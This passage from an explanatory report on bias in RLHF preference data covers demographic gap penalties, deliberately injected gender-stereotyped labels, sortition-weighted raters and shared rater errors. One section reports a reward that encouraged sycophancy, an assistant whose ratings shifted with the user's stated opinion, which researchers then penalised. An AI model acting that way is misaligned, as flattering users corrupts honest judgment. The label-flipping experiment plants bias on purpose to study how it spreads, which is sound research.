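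One of their remedies is to score both sets of answers under the same prompt. Take a medical question about a woman and the same question about a man. The developer rewrites the answers for the man so that they refer to a woman, changing only words such as "he" and "male", and scores them under the woman's prompt. The gap is then

average score of answers written for the woman − average score of rewritten answers written for the man

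Any constant attached to the woman's prompt shifts both averages equally, so it cancels out of the gap between them. The developer repeats the comparison under the man's prompt and penalises both gaps during training. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced differences between groups without lowering overall quality.

The assistant should still give different answers when the group matters, for example when a man and a woman ask which cancer screenings they need. An audit that treated every difference as bias would penalise correct medical advice, so the researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled each pair by whether the demographic detail should affect the answer.

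### Gender bias injected into preference labels

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) traces a known bias from the labels to the assistant. In the task, the assistant reads a description of a person and recommends one of two occupations. Women hold at least 90% of the positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. Each description has two versions, one with a woman's name and one with a man's.

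They started with a language model's preferences between the two recommendations. Between 52% and 58% of these preferences already fitted the gender stereotype. They then flipped each preference that went against the stereotype with probability q, which ranged from 0 to 1. If 55% of the preferences fitted the stereotype at first, a q of 0.4 would raise that share to 73%. A q of 1 raises it to 100% from any starting share.

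At each dose, they fine-tuned five ordinary reward models on 400 of these preferences. Each reward model chose the better of the available answers for 1,000 other people, again with both names, and they trained an assistant on its choices. They tested the assistant on about 200 new job cases and on 100 pairs of films, each with one film that women had rated more favourably and one that men had. An assistant whose answers didn't depend on the name would match the stereotype half the time.

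As q rose, assistants trained with the ordinary reward models made substantially more stereotyped job recommendations. They also made more stereotyped film recommendations, even though the biased labels were only about jobs. Results were similar for three base models.

The researchers extended their work on admissions by comparing these reward models with one based on a rubric. They broke Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 behaviours, such as overstating certainty, and used the 89 that varied most in their tests or that they wanted to adjust. A language model scores each answer on every behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. When they fitted the weights to the same biased preferences, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little at any dose of bias.

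The rubric has an item for discrimination. A grader scores it by removing the demographic details from the prompt and checking whether the assistant's judgment changes. The item records whether the assistant treated people differently, but not which group benefited. The labels can therefore change the item's weight, but can't make it reward sending women to one job and men to the other. The labels could still reward that pattern through other items that correlate with stereotyped answers.

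The rubric had more favourable training data in this comparison. Gaebler and colleagues fitted its weights to 200 biased preferences and about 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks, but fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on biased preferences alone. Some of the rubric's stability may come from the unaltered rankings diluting the biased preferences.

The reward models also chose from fixed sets of candidate answers. An assistant that writes new answers throughout training has more chances to find ones that score well on the rubric for bad reasons. Training can also shift the assistant towards behaviours that the rubric doesn't cover and the developer therefore doesn't control. The researchers ran each setting only once, and the model they were training also did the grading.

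A rubric can also reveal a bad incentive. For one of the three base models, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward encouraged behavior that the constitution discourages. After the researchers replaced that weight with a penalty, the assistant's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The penalty also worked for a type of text they had left out of training. An earlier version of the sycophancy item looked for praise, which good work may deserve, so they changed it to test whether the assistant's judgment shifts with the user's opinion.

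### Reweighting raters

If some groups are over-represented among the raters, a developer can change whose ratings count. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery with demographic quotas. They applied it to 1,394 PRISM raters, setting quotas to match US population figures for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 people.

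They trained one assistant only on the panel's comparisons. For another, they kept everyone's comparisons but weighted each rater by π, the chance that the lottery would select that person:

training loss = sum of (π × the rater's average loss) / sum of π

Taking each rater's average first stops people who made many comparisons from dominating.

The assistants answered 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write. An AI judge ranked the answers by how well they followed the principles. The table gives results for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters.

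| Comparison | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel against all raters unweighted | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
| Weighted raters against all raters unweighted | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |
| Panel against PRISM's own US-representative subset | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |

Better representation can't easily explain why the panel did so much better than the weights. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw, so both methods target the same population. The panel supplied only 5,737 comparisons and the US subset 9,541, against 57,750 for all raters. Both small datasets beat both large ones, which suggests that size or repetition played a part. The order stayed the same when the researchers trained the two small-data assistants for fewer steps. However, they drew only one panel for the main experiment, and none of the five assistants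 they compared was trained on a random panel of the same size. The 2-point gain from weighting is the better estimate of what representation adds.

The panel matched the US population on seven traits, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

Reweighting also can't fix a question that groups interpret differently. Suppose a developer wants informative answers and asks raters which of two answers is more helpful. All the raters would agree on which is more informative, and 80% of group 1 choose that answer. Group 2 takes "helpful" to mean "kind", and only 30% choose the informative answer. If group 1 supplies 80% of the raters, the informative answer gets 70% of the votes. Reweighting to match a population split evenly between the groups lowers its share to 55%. The weighted sample is now representative, but the labels are further from what the developer wanted. Clearer instructions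 would fix this, so the developer should test the questions before adjusting the weights.

### Errors that all raters share

When every group makes the same error, reweighting the groups can't remove it. Agreement between raters won't reveal the error either, and the error can raise agreement. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters choose each half the time. Two raters then agree 50% of the time. If tiredness makes everyone choose the more soothing answer 70% of the time, agreement rises to 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A developer who measures quality by agreement would think the ratings had improved.

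*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) analyses this kind of error. If a fraction f of the judgments come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a 50% chance becomes 53%, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift. A Bradley–Terry reward model would score such answers 0.12 points higher. Under the training formula given earlier, with β = 4, that would raise their share from 50% to 62%.

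Shared conditions also make the ratings less informative than the same number of independent ratings. If raters work in groups of n and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 48. An ordinary confidence interval, which assumes independent raters, would be more than four times too narrow.

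These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among raters of AI answers. That strain changes their preferences is also a hypothesis. Most published evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who see far more disturbing material. But companies often hire raters through a few contractors, each concentrated in particular regions. If working conditions differ between contractors, the effect of those conditions could look like a difference between nationalities.

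Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether preferences drift during a session and whether many raters change at the same time, for instance after a run of distressing prompts. The developer has to rule out changes in topic, instructions and the model that wrote the answers as causes, which requires timestamps and rater identities. Checking for drift won't find an error that was there from the start. To find one, a developer can mix in comparisons with known correct answers and see whether raters from every group get the same ones wrong.
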